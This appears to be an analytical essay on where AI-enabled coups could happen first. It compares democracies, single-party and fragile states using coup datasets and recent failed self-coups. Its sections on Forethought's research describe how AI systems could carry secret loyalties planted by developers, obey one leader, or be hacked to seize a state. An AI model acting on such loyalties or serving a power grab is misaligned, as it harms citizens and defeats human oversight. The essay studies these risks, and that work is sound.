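# Where AI-enabled coups could happen first: established democracies, single-party states and fragile states compared

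## What is an AI-enabled coup, and what has to be in place for one?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of executive power by people who already belong to the state, most often army officers. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which artificial intelligence supplies labour, force, planning or access that would otherwise need many human helpers. There is no clear historical example. Rulers and plotters have always depended on other people, but sufficiently capable AI might end that dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the AI strategy research institute Forethought, makes this argument and concludes that a very small group, or one person, could take over a state this way, even an established democracy.

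On their account the danger does not depend on a country's political system, since someone could turn advanced AI against a democracy or an autocracy. The history of coups gives some reason to expect more variation than that. A consolidated democracy is one old and settled enough that its risk of breakdown has fallen durably, and soldiers there almost never try to take over. A single-party state is an autocracy in which one party controls office, promotion and the armed forces; China is the largest. A fragile state has weak control of its territory, weak administration and contested legitimacy. Many fragile states sit in what scholars call the coup trap, where poverty raises the risk of a coup and each coup raises the risk of the next. An army that has staged one is much more likely to try again, according to an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, *Are Military Coups Going Out of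 Style?*

### What counts as a coup

Scholars long counted coups by different rules. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared 14 earlier studies and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Later datasets have built on this definition.

Each part of the definition excludes some events. The target must be the chief executive, so Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor rations committed a mutiny rather than a coup. The plotters must come from within the state, but they can be civilians. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the army. The act must be illegal, though it need not be violent, which excludes the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in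 2008. It must also be overt, so Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held it for three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) uses ten days instead.

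Coups differ from revolutions and foreign invasions in who removes the government. In a revolution, the mass of the population does, as in South Korea in 1960, when protests led President Syngman Rhee to resign without anyone inside the government trying to seize power. In a foreign invasion, an outside army does, as when Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. A coup can still have foreign backing. The overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although they would probably not have done so without the CIA.

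It is harder to distinguish a coup from an executive takeover, in which a leader who took office lawfully dismantles the limits on his or her power. This can happen suddenly, as a self-coup or *autogolpe*, or in steps over years. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their candidate list because the executive itself seized power. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described the usual course. The leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and moves legal authority into the executive until no check remains, though it is hard to date when that happens. Venezuela was his fullest example.

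Because of this exclusion, a country's clean record in a coup dataset is evidence about its soldiers and officials, but little evidence about its presidents. The term AI-enabled coup covers both military and executive coups. Davidson thinks mature democracies are fairly robust to military coups but have lately looked much less robust to executive ones.

The datasets also exclude coups led by the head of an AI company, a prominent plotter in Forethought's scenarios. A chief executive who took control of a state through its own military software would belong neither to the state apparatus nor to a popular movement. Past coups are a poor guide to how often this might happen, because the counting rules would have excluded any similar case.

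### Why plotters need people

A coup needs people's cooperation both to take power and to use it. Soldiers, ministry employees and other workers can all withhold their effort. Davidson mentioned military rulers in Ghana who handed government back after discontent had spread so widely that they could no longer run the country. The cooperation requirement of a seizure of power is the number of people who must either actively help or not intervene for it to succeed.

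A coup needs far more soldiers to stand aside than to take part. A few battalions have often been enough, provided that the rest of the army did not intervene. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, is about why the rest so often stays in barracks. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana at length.

Singh proposes that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", in words quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Officers on both sides belong to the same country and army. Few want a civil war, and fewer want to be on the losing side of one, so each officer tries to work out what the others will do and does the same. Singh rejects two familiar views: that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side, and that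 it is a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side.

Before a coup, these expectations protect the government. Officers who dislike it still assume that their colleagues would arrest a rebel, and because everyone assumes this, it is true. Plotters win if they can convince officers that the coup has already succeeded. A minority can therefore prevail over a majority that would have preferred the old government, because members of the majority do not know they are one and finding out is dangerous.

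Singh's statistical support comes largely from comparing plots by the rank of their leaders. Plots led by generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking officers, which do better than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. He attributes this to senior commanders' greater ability to make success look inevitable. Albrecht and colleagues later found a similar gap in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, against 29 per cent for officers outside it. The study classifies officers by political position rather than rank, so a colonel in the ruling junta counts as an insider and a general without a political role does not.

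The gap may also exist because higher rank brings more troops and weapons, as *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book of the same name, pointed out. Capable machines could give a junior plotter more force, but that would not be enough if generals win because colleagues believe them. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) favours belief and position over brute strength. It models coups as coordination among elites and argues that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower.

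Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's general theory but objects that Singh gives too little room to ideology and to civilians. He also notes that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising. His order ended it because the country held him divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and announced their victory, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These examples still fit a theory of expectations, but they show that officers' expectations depend on whom the country regards as entitled to give orders, which varies a great deal between states.

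### Twenty people, or five

AI could make a plot more likely to hold together by reducing the number of people who must cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with an independent 90% chance of staying loyal. The chance that all 20 stay loyal is about 12%. If AI did the work of 15 of them without fail, the plot would depend on only five people. With each still 90% likely to stay loyal, the chance that all five do would be about 59%, nearly five times as high.

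Fifteen people deciding independently would all comply with probability 0.21, so replacing them with a single AI system improves the plotters' odds if its chance of complying exceeds 0.21. Copies of one model will tend to comply or refuse together, so a model that reliably refuses would deprive the plotters of all 15 replacements at once.

People do not decide independently, and Singh's theory is about how they influence each other. Suppose everyone responds to the same signal, while each person's average probability of staying remains 0.9. Half the time the plot looks likely to succeed, and each person stays with probability 0.99. The other half it looks doomed, and each stays with probability 0.81. All 20 people then stay with probability 0.42, and a group of five with probability 0.65. Using AI to cut the group from 20 to five therefore multiplies the probability that the plot holds by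 about 1.6, compared with about five when people decide independently. If everyone always moved together, the plot would hold with probability 0.9 at any size, and cutting the headcount would not help.

So the simple sum overstates what plotters gain from having fewer accomplices. It may also miss a larger effect. A force that visibly cannot be talked out of obeying the plotters would make the remaining officers more likely to expect the coup to succeed, and Singh argues that such expectations decide the outcome. One defector who warns the government could shift those expectations just as much against the coup. Nobody has observed a coup of this kind, so which effect would be stronger is a guess.

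Capozza makes two further corrections. In his model, a participant's weight depends on arms, command and proximity to power, and numbers alone add nothing. Replacing 15 clerks would therefore achieve little, but replacing the commander of a unit near the presidential palace might achieve a lot. He also argues that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution, which would explain why about half of coups succeed even as attempts become rarer. If he is right, AI that improved plotters' chances would mostly lead to more attempts, and anyone tracking only the success rate would see no change.

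### How AI could replace the people

Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that if such systems matched the human brain in computing efficiency, AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. It stressed in April 2025 that these capabilities were far beyond existing systems. Models have improved a good deal since, but the full set of capabilities, especially robots that could replace an army, is still beyond anything available in October 2026. Assuming such systems are developed, Forethought identifies three risk factors.

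Singular loyalty describes an AI workforce that obeys one leader instead of the law or the institution. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that military systems follow his orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* does not predict such loyalty by default, since governments and militaries would face pressure to build systems that respect the law. It warns that this pressure could give way in a war or an emergency, and that nobody may know how to specify the right behaviour when, say, a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Its scenarios show that singular loyalty could arise, but they are weaker evidence about how likely it is, which depends mostly on whether armies would field fully autonomous forces before settling whose orders those forces should follow.

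The paper also argues that human reluctance to follow unlawful orders has checked power throughout history. But most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Where officers join the likely winner, replacing them with AI removes only a weak check. Davidson describes American soldiers, by contrast, as strongly loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too, so automation there could remove a strong check. Replacing soldiers with AI might therefore make the most difference in states where soldiers have been most dependable.

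A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely culprit is a senior executive at a leading AI company, who could have one generation of models build the same disposition into the next until compromised systems reached the government or the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, but Davidson and his co-authors described that deception as basic and easy to discover, and said that planting a secret loyalty unnoticed in a prominent system would have been very difficult at the time. It could become easier if AI takes over the development work, leaving few human witnesses, or if outside auditors have weaker tools than the company they are checking. Better detection would make it harder, and Davidson and his co-authors do not claim to know whether concealment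 or detection will improve more.

Exclusive access arises when only a few people can use AI capabilities that others cannot match. This could happen if costs or government centralisation left only one or two developers of frontier systems, the most capable models at a given time. It could also happen within one organisation, if security rules shut out ordinary staff but exempted those at the top. Rival groups with the same tools could still check one another, so the size of the gap matters more than the level of capability.

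AI with singular or secret loyalties becomes dangerous mainly once a state uses AI in its ministries and armed forces. Exclusive access to the best AI can be dangerous even without this, because a group far ahead of everyone else might secretly build its own force of new weapons. If the state has already deployed autonomous military systems, the group might also hack them and take control. The factors also reinforce one another; for example, someone with sole use of the best AI could more easily plant loyalties that nobody else could find.

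A coup or executive takeover that people still carry out, with AI assisting them, requires much less and could happen sooner. AI could help with political strategy and propaganda, or search a constitution for weak points. Surveillance and censorship need fewer willing officials if software does most of the work. Stead and Hobbs argue in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always relied on a ruling coalition of military, intelligence and civilian leaders who could turn on them, and that AI loyal to the leader could weaken its hold.

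Davidson thinks this kind of help favours executive takeovers in particular. They are long and depend on outmanoeuvring opponents, so having better advice than those opponents is a large advantage. Leaders must also normally keep a broad coalition content and justify each step to it. His argument depends on unequal access. If courts, opposition parties and journalists use comparable systems, the same tools help them notice and contest the leader's actions.

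### The five preconditions

Five features of a state affect how feasible each of these routes is. Institutional depth, civilian control and the rule of law raise the number of people who must go along with a seizure of power. Government use of AI can lower that number, and access to frontier systems determines who can take advantage of the reduction.

| Precondition | Meaning | Pathways it bears on most |
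|---|---|---|
| Institutional depth | How many separate bodies, such as courts, legislatures and regional governments, hold real power of their own | Executive takeover, and keeping power after a coup |
| Civilian control | The armed forces obey lawful civilian authorities and do not act as a political force of their own | Conventional military coup; singular loyalty in military AI |
| Rule of law | Courts and officials can make an unlawful order fail, even one from the top | Executive takeover; singular loyalty |
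| AI use in government | How much of the work of officials and soldiers AI systems do | Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and the hacking of state systems |
| Access to frontier systems | Who can use the most capable models, and how far ahead of everyone else they are | Exclusive access; secret loyalty; AI help with planning |

Civilian control of the military and the rule of law usually go together, but automation could strengthen the first while weakening the second. A military system that carried out every order from an elected president would satisfy a crude idea of civilian control, because no general could use it against the government. It would also remove a veto point, meaning a person or body able to stop or delay an unlawful order, such as a court, a legislature or an officer who refuses. Davidson suggested on AXRP that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed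 simply to follow the commander-in-chief. If so, a country could legally automate its army in a way that protects it against a coup by soldiers but leaves it more open to a takeover by its president.

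## Why have coups been so rare in established democracies?

Meyersson, in a paper on how coups affect economic development, counts 232 successful coups in 94 states since 1950, about a quarter of which removed democratically elected leaders. Hardly any of those leaders governed a rich country with a long history of elections. Scholars offer several explanations for what protects such countries, and it matters which is right because AI would weaken some protections much more than others.

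### The record

Most of the evidence concerns successful coups, because studies of democratic survival record the year in which a democracy broke down and don't include failed attempts. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, counted 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them and executive takeovers 27. Six came during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

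*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) gives the same division for three other datasets. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 on political competition and limits on the executive. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records when countries first held competitive elections in which virtually all adults could vote. Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties.

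| Count | Period | Ended by coup (%) | Ended by the incumbent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | 1789–2008 | 61 | 30 |
| Lexical Index | From the early 1800s | 51 | 39 |
| Polity | From the early 1800s | 44 | 49 |
| Freedom House | From 1972 | 23 | 76 |

Coups make up a small share of the democratic breakdowns in Freedom House's data, partly because its ratings start in 1972 and coups have since become much rarer. Treisman also sets a lower bar for breakdown with these data, counting any fall from "free" to "partly free", which includes milder damage by elected leaders. He concludes that incumbent takeovers now outnumber coups because coups have declined steeply, and that incumbents are ending democracies at about the historical rate. *Electoral Reversals* links the decline in coups since the early 1990s to international pressure, which affected countries that depended on Western aid most.

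Older democracies are much less likely to fall to coups. Svolik estimates that a new democracy has a 1 in 33 chance of falling to a coup in any year, and that after about two decades the chance drops to 1 in 200. Over 20 years, the higher rate adds up to a 46% chance of a successful coup and the lower rate to just under 10%. The lower rate is an average across all older democracies, so it probably overstates the danger in the richest.

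### Consolidation and the income threshold

The political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan wrote in 1996 that democracy is consolidated when it has become "the only game in town". They meant that no significant group is trying to overthrow the system or secede from the state, most of the public still prefers democratic procedures even in a severe crisis, and everyone in politics expects to settle conflicts under the law.

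This describes stable democracies well but explains little about how countries become stable. Part of it is close to circular, since a country where nobody attempts coups is by definition a country without coups. The part about public opinion is easier to test. Treisman re-examined a study by Claassen, which combined answers to 52 survey questions from 1988 to 2017 and found that public support for democracy fell before democratic quality did. When Treisman separated the countries by type, the effect held for weaker, merely electoral democracies but was close to zero for liberal ones. However, the study measured democratic quality in general, and few liberal democracies had a coup in those years, so the result is weak evidence about how soldiers behave.

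*What Makes Democracies Endure?*, by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors, followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, observing 101 democracies and 40 transitions to dictatorship. It argued that economic development helps democracies survive. Dictatorships were no more likely to democratise as they grew richer, so it argued that development does not create democracies. In 1997 Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy in the data had fallen above a certain level of income.

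Jason Brownlee, in Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016), puts that level at $8,043 per person, excluding oil, in 2005 prices adjusted for purchasing power. This was Argentina's income in 1975, the year before a junta deposed President Isabel Perón. Mainwaring, in *Democratic Breakdown in Argentina, 1976*, also notes that no richer democracy broke down between 1945 and 1990.

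The threshold is only the income of the richest democracy that failed, not a point at which something changes inside a country. A single new case can therefore raise it, and Turkey may have. Its army removed governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, when income was about $3,200, $4,500 and $5,300, well below Argentina's. But by 2010, under Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey was more than a quarter richer than Argentina had been, and Brownlee thought it was sliding into authoritarian rule anyway. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* names Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand as the wealthiest democracies ever to revert to autocracy; the army was responsible only in Thailand.

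The Thai coup of 2006 is hard for the other theories to explain too. Ulfelder (2010) notes in *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* that Thailand had been democratic for 15 years, had transferred power peacefully between parties and had enjoyed several years of solid growth. He argues that theories based on wealth or age describe broad patterns well but are little help in predicting when a particular democracy will fail, or who will end it.

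Researchers also dispute whether income is the cause. Rich countries are mostly democratic, but *Income and Democracy* (2009) compares each country with itself over time and finds that the link largely disappears. This suggests that older features of a country may have made it both rich and democratic. Other researchers recover the link with longer historical data or different methods. The dispute matters less for the narrower question of coups. If some deep feature of Denmark explains both its wealth and its army's staying out of politics, wealth is still a good sign that the army will continue to do so. But wealth would be a poor guide to what happens when a new technology changes how coups work.

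### Svolik's change-point study

A democracy may reach its 25th year because no officer would now consider a coup, or because a fragile system has been lucky. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014, in print 2015) therefore treats consolidation as a quality that can't be observed directly and infers it from the pattern of breakdowns across many countries.

He uses a change-point model, a statistical model in which a rate shifts at an unknown time that the researcher estimates from the data. The simplest version assumes that every democracy has an annual coup risk of *p* until it is *k* years old and *q* after that. The probability that a democracy survives for *t* years, where *t* is greater than *k*, is (1 − *p*)^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*t* − *k*). The probability that it falls in year *t*, where *t* is no greater than *k*, is (1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1) × *p*. Multiplying these terms for all the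 democracies in the data gives the probability of the whole historical record under any choice of *p*, *q* and *k*. The researcher can then work out which values fit the record best and how uncertain they are.

Svolik says that democracies consolidate only if the drop from *p* to *q* is large, lasting and statistically significant, and happens at a well-defined age. He tests coups and takeovers separately because a combined rate could hide a fall in one if the other stayed steady.

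Svolik finds that the risk of a coup falls as a democracy ages, but he finds no comparable fall in the risk of a takeover, in which an elected leader dismantles democracy. Poor and stagnating economies raise both risks. Coups were more common than takeovers during the Cold War and are most likely in former military dictatorships. Takeovers happen more in new democracies that have a presidential constitution or are rich in natural resources.

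One reason for caution about the coup result is that the weakest democracies fail first. Suppose half of 100 new democracies had a permanent annual coup risk of 5.5% and the other half 0.5%, for an average of 3%, or about 1 in 33. After 20 years, coups would have ended about two-thirds of the risky half and a tenth of the safe half. The average risk among the survivors would be about 1.8%, or 1 in 55, although no country had become safer. Reaching 1 in 200 would require a more lopsided mix, and this sorting lowers the average gradually instead of at a particular age, but it could still account for part of the fall.

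Svolik finds that older democracies have a lower risk of coups but not of takeovers. The takeover result rests on 27 cases over two centuries, so he could easily have missed a modest decline. Treisman does find a decline in takeovers. In the Polity data, older democracies have a lower risk of both coups and takeovers. In the Freedom House data, age has a statistically significant effect on takeovers but not on coups, the reverse of Svolik's pattern, although that dataset contains few coups. The two also model age differently, since Svolik looks for a sudden change in risk at some age, while Treisman assumes that each additional year matters a little less than the one before.

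Both sets of results are consistent with a low risk of military coups in long-lived democracies, but they differ on the risk from elected leaders. In 2021, Treisman estimated that the chance of a breakdown in the United States was extremely low, and in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) still attributed recent backsliding largely to the low incomes and young institutions of newer democracies. Kaufman (2025) is less sure that the old structural protections still limit the risk, and describes American democracy as under severe pressure.

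### Four reasons why soldiers might stay out

Elections may protect a government from coups because they give its opponents a lawful way to remove it. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) argues that ambitious insiders have a reason to seize power because some benefits of being leader cannot be shared with allies, but that credible elections give them a chance of getting the job later without the bloodshed and waste of a coup. On this account, a losing party will accept defeat only if it trusts the winners to hold another election.

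*Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014), which covers about 3,000 elections since 1788, found that constitutional breakdowns become rarer with each change of government. On average it takes nine elections before a government first loses and leaves office, 3.4 more for the second such change and another 2.3 for the third. Breakdowns still occurred in the Philippines in 1972 after four changes and in Italy in 1922 after six. Przeworski estimates that countries become immune after somewhere between five and nine changes, depending on whether Vichy France counts as a breakdown.

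His list of breakdowns does not include Venezuela, where voters had changed the governing party six times by the time Hugo Chávez took office. Chávez kept holding elections, but Svolik classes his rule as a takeover. Alternation in office therefore seems to protect better against generals, who stop elections, than against presidents, who can keep holding unfair ones. Generals do not usually run for office, so its effect on them must be partly indirect. An opposition party that expects to win next time has less reason to ask the army for help.

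A professional army is another possible explanation. In 1957 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that officers who see themselves as experts serving the state, with their own sphere of responsibility, will leave politics to politicians. The evidence is easiest to see where this attitude was missing. A study of Latin America by Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán found that democracies broke down more often where the main political actors did not value democracy. Treisman reran the analysis and found that the result depended on Argentina and Uruguay. Before each of the five breakdowns in those countries, one of the main actors was an army that had radical aims and preferred dictatorship, and four of the five breakdowns were coups. Svolik's finding that former military dictatorships are the most prone to coups fits this explanation. So does a dissertation by Cho (2015), which argues that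 the way a state organises its armed forces affects how they respond to democratisation. None of this proves that professional norms hold soldiers back in countries like Canada, because we can't tell whether soldiers there would refuse to take power or have just never had a realistic chance to.

Wealth is the explanation with the most statistical support. According to *Democracy, Development and the International System*, 94% of countries with an income above $10,000 per person held free and competitive elections in 1999, against 18% of those below $2,000. Treisman's estimates from Polity data imply that when income doubles, the risk of a coup is about 42% lower and the risk of a takeover about a third lower. The link is weaker in some regions. *Level of Development and Democracy* tested Latin America alone, in case the very richest and poorest countries were producing the global link, and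 found that income predicted democracy poorly there. In Treisman's own test, the protective effect of income reappeared when he left out Argentina and Uruguay. The distribution of income seems to matter less. Treisman found no sign that inequality raised the risk of breakdown, and Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, describe the evidence from the era of coups as mixed.

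It is less clear why wealth should deter soldiers from staging coups. Treisman reports a common explanation, that people in rich countries are better educated and connected, so they can watch their rulers and resist them. If so, wealth prevents coups partly by making it harder to rule people without their consent.

Finally, plotters may expect to fail. If officers join the likely winner, as Singh argues, a plot in an old democracy is unlikely to succeed, since almost everyone there assumes that the government will win. This is hard to test because a plot that nobody believes in never gets started, and so leaves little evidence. The explanation also overlaps with the others, since a record of peaceful elections, an obedient officer corps and a well-organised public all give plotters good reason to expect defeat. Ulfelder adds that expectations can also work against democracy, because a party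 or an army may seize power out of fear that a rival is about to, even if all of them would rather keep the elected system.

### Chile, France and Spain

Chile in 1973 is the strongest case against relying on a democratic tradition. Governments had changed hands at the polls five times since the last breakdown, and constitutional rule had lasted about four decades. By Svolik's estimates, the danger of a military coup should have passed long before. Chile was poorer than Argentina was in 1975, so its coup is consistent with the income threshold, but income does not explain why the coup happened when it did.

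Chile's army had a strong reputation for staying out of politics. When a tank regiment rebelled in Santiago in June 1973, the army's commander, Carlos Prats, put the revolt down. By late August he had lost the support of his fellow generals and resigned. His successor, Augusto Pinochet, joined the coup that overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September. Officers' habit of obeying their commander had protected the government in June, when that commander was loyal to the constitution, but in September it brought the army into the coup. Many in the opposition also feared that another three years of Allende would do permanent damage, so the prospect of the next election did much less to calm them.

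France came close to the same outcome in 1958 without a coup in the usual sense. On 13 May, settlers who wanted Algeria to stay French stormed the government headquarters in Algiers, and army officers took over the movement and demanded a new government in Paris. Paratroopers from Algeria seized Corsica, and officers drew up plans to land near the capital. The National Assembly then voted to make Charles de Gaulle prime minister, and he replaced the constitution within months. Polity classifies the episode as a democratic breakdown. Treisman left it out of his table because de Gaulle's rise fitted none of his categories.

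A count of coups can miss cases in which the threat of one was enough. French politicians believed that the army might move against them and that few units would defend the Republic, so the officers got much of what they wanted without a battle.

In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers with the help of elite parachute units, hoping to stop de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. De Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with the rebels. The revolt collapsed within days. The wider army did not support it, and the generals needed conscripts to drive the trucks, run the communications and guard the bases.

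Spain in February 1981 had few of the protections that the theories describe. It had held its first free elections since Francisco Franco's dictatorship less than four years earlier, no governing party had yet lost an election, and many senior officers had made their careers under Franco. Its income was close to what Argentina's had been in 1975. When about 200 Civil Guards stormed parliament and General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets of Valencia, most other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos telephoned them one by one, then appeared on television in uniform to say that the Crown would not tolerate an attempt to stop the democratic process by force. The other commanders stayed loyal, and the plotters surrendered the next day.

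Officers' expectations of one another can explain why the Spanish plot failed. Wealth, an established habit of elections and a professional officer corps cannot, because Spain had too little of each. The king mattered because he was the officers' commander-in-chief and Franco's chosen successor, so even those who distrusted the politicians took his word as a sign of what their colleagues would do. Expectations also fit both French episodes, though they are much better at explaining how a crisis ended than at predicting which countries would have one.

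### A record from a world that needed many people

Every coup in these datasets needed many people's cooperation, so coups could be rare in old democracies for either of two reasons. Perhaps almost nobody with the means to attempt one wants to, or perhaps some people would like to but know they could never recruit enough others. Survival statistics cannot distinguish these explanations, because both would produce a long run of years without an attempt. Much of the danger from AI depends on which is true. AI that replaced the helpers would change little if almost nobody wants a coup, but if recruitment is the obstacle, it could make attempts likely in countries that have had none for a century.

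The French and Spanish cases are some evidence for the second possibility. In 1961 and 1981, experienced commanders were willing to use force against an elected government and failed because too few others joined them. But both cases are old, and both armies had unusual grievances, over the loss of Algeria in France and the end of the dictatorship in Spain. No similar plot has surfaced in most long-established democracies since, but a plot by someone who never recruited anyone else would not have surfaced.

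AI would probably not weaken all four protections together. However capable machines became, fair elections would still give losers a reason to wait, as long as the people in power kept holding them. A professional army protects a country only while a coup needs soldiers. Wealth might protect less than it has if it worked by giving citizens the means to resist. The expectation that a coup would fail could change fastest, perhaps overnight, after one convincing demonstration that machines would obey a coup's leaders.

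Treisman warns that forecasts from past data hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist. The same caveat applies to Svolik's 1 in 200 figure, which measures how often coups succeeded against democracies that had lasted two decades. Plotters in those cases had to persuade other people, so we can't infer from it how often coups would succeed if plotters didn't need to.

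## Would democratic institutions stop an elected leader who used AI to stay in power?

An elected leader who wants to keep power unlawfully has a large advantage over any army plotter because he already commands the armed forces, appoints the ministers and can put his orders in a legal form. Svolik's data suggest that a democracy's age protects it less from such leaders than from military coups. Between 2020 and 2024, presidents of the United States, Brazil and South Korea each tried to override an election or a legislature and failed. None had AI that could replace the people he needed, so these cases show who those people were and what happened when they refused.

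### South Korea, Brazil and the United States

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, claiming there were "anti-state forces" within the opposition. The constitution allows a president to do this in a war or comparable emergency, but he must end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly votes for it. The outcome therefore depended on whether enough lawmakers could reach the chamber. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes how armed soldiers arrived by helicopter and tried to storm it while citizens, lawmakers and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances. About two and a half hours after the announcement, the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon backed down within six hours of declaring it.

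Several officers had slowed the operation. The officer in charge of airspace at the command that defends the capital held up the helicopters for more than half an hour because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he stopped reinforcements before they crossed the Han River, and that his commander had told him to bring lawmakers out of the building. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon himself ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denies giving it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had done their duties half-heartedly.

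Yoon also needed officials to carry out the decree. According to the Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026), the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, gave two orders that night. He told the official in charge of exit bans to report for work and the head of the prison service to check how many people the prisons could hold. The ministry's inspector, Ryu Hyuk, resigned rather than take part. Yoon avoided another check by barely consulting his cabinet. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called in 11 members shortly before the broadcast and called nine others too late or not at all. Several of the 11 testified that he simply told them his decision.

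In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). A separate seven-year sentence, for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest, is already final. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut a third sentence, for sending drones into North Korea, from 30 years to 23. The court found that Yoon wanted to provoke an incident that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

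The drone flights went ahead. They needed only a small unit, and no one in it had to confront a fellow citizen. The plan faltered when soldiers had to push through a crowd of their own people.

In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. Prosecutors later alleged that his circle had drafted a decree to overturn the result and planned to kill Lula. In December Bolsonaro discussed the decree with the heads of the armed forces. The commanders of the army and air force testified that they refused to support it. According to prosecutors, the navy's commander offered his troops. Without the army the plan went no further, and Lula took office on 1 January 2023.

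A week later Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, many of them hoping the army would step in. Lula put the capital's police under federal control instead of deploying the army, and the police cleared the buildings the same day. The army made no move against him, though that night it kept the police away from a protest camp outside its headquarters.

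In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months. He is serving the sentence at home because of poor health, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). Congress has since overridden Lula's veto of a law that shortens sentences for coup-related crimes, and the court suspended the law while it considers whether it is constitutional. The Rio Times' *Four Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Law* (2026) reports that four justices had voted to uphold it by 4 December 2026, with voting open until 15 December. Even if the law survives, Bolsonaro's sentence will be reduced only if the court that supervises it recalculates it.

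Donald Trump lost the US presidential election of November 2020 and spent two months trying to reverse the result. Judges, including some he had appointed, rejected about 60 lawsuits from his campaign and its allies. He called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than the margin of defeat. Raffensperger refused. Republican leaders in the Arizona and Michigan legislatures also refused to replace their states' electors.

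Trump also considered replacing the acting attorney general with Jeffrey Clark, who was willing to tell states that the Justice Department had serious concerns about the vote. Senior officials threatened to resign together if he did, and Trump dropped the idea. Vice-President Mike Pence, who presided over the count of electoral votes on 6 January 2021, refused to reject any. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol that afternoon and interrupted the count, but Congress reconvened that night and finished it before dawn.

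Trump has faced no lasting legal penalty for trying to overturn the 2020 election. The House of Representatives impeached him, but the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict, short of the required two-thirds. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023. The Supreme Court then ruled that presidents are immune from prosecution for many official acts, including Trump's discussions with Justice Department officials, and prosecutors dropped the case after he won the 2024 election. A Georgia prosecutor dropped the state's case in November 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) says the pardons undermined the legitimacy of the courts.

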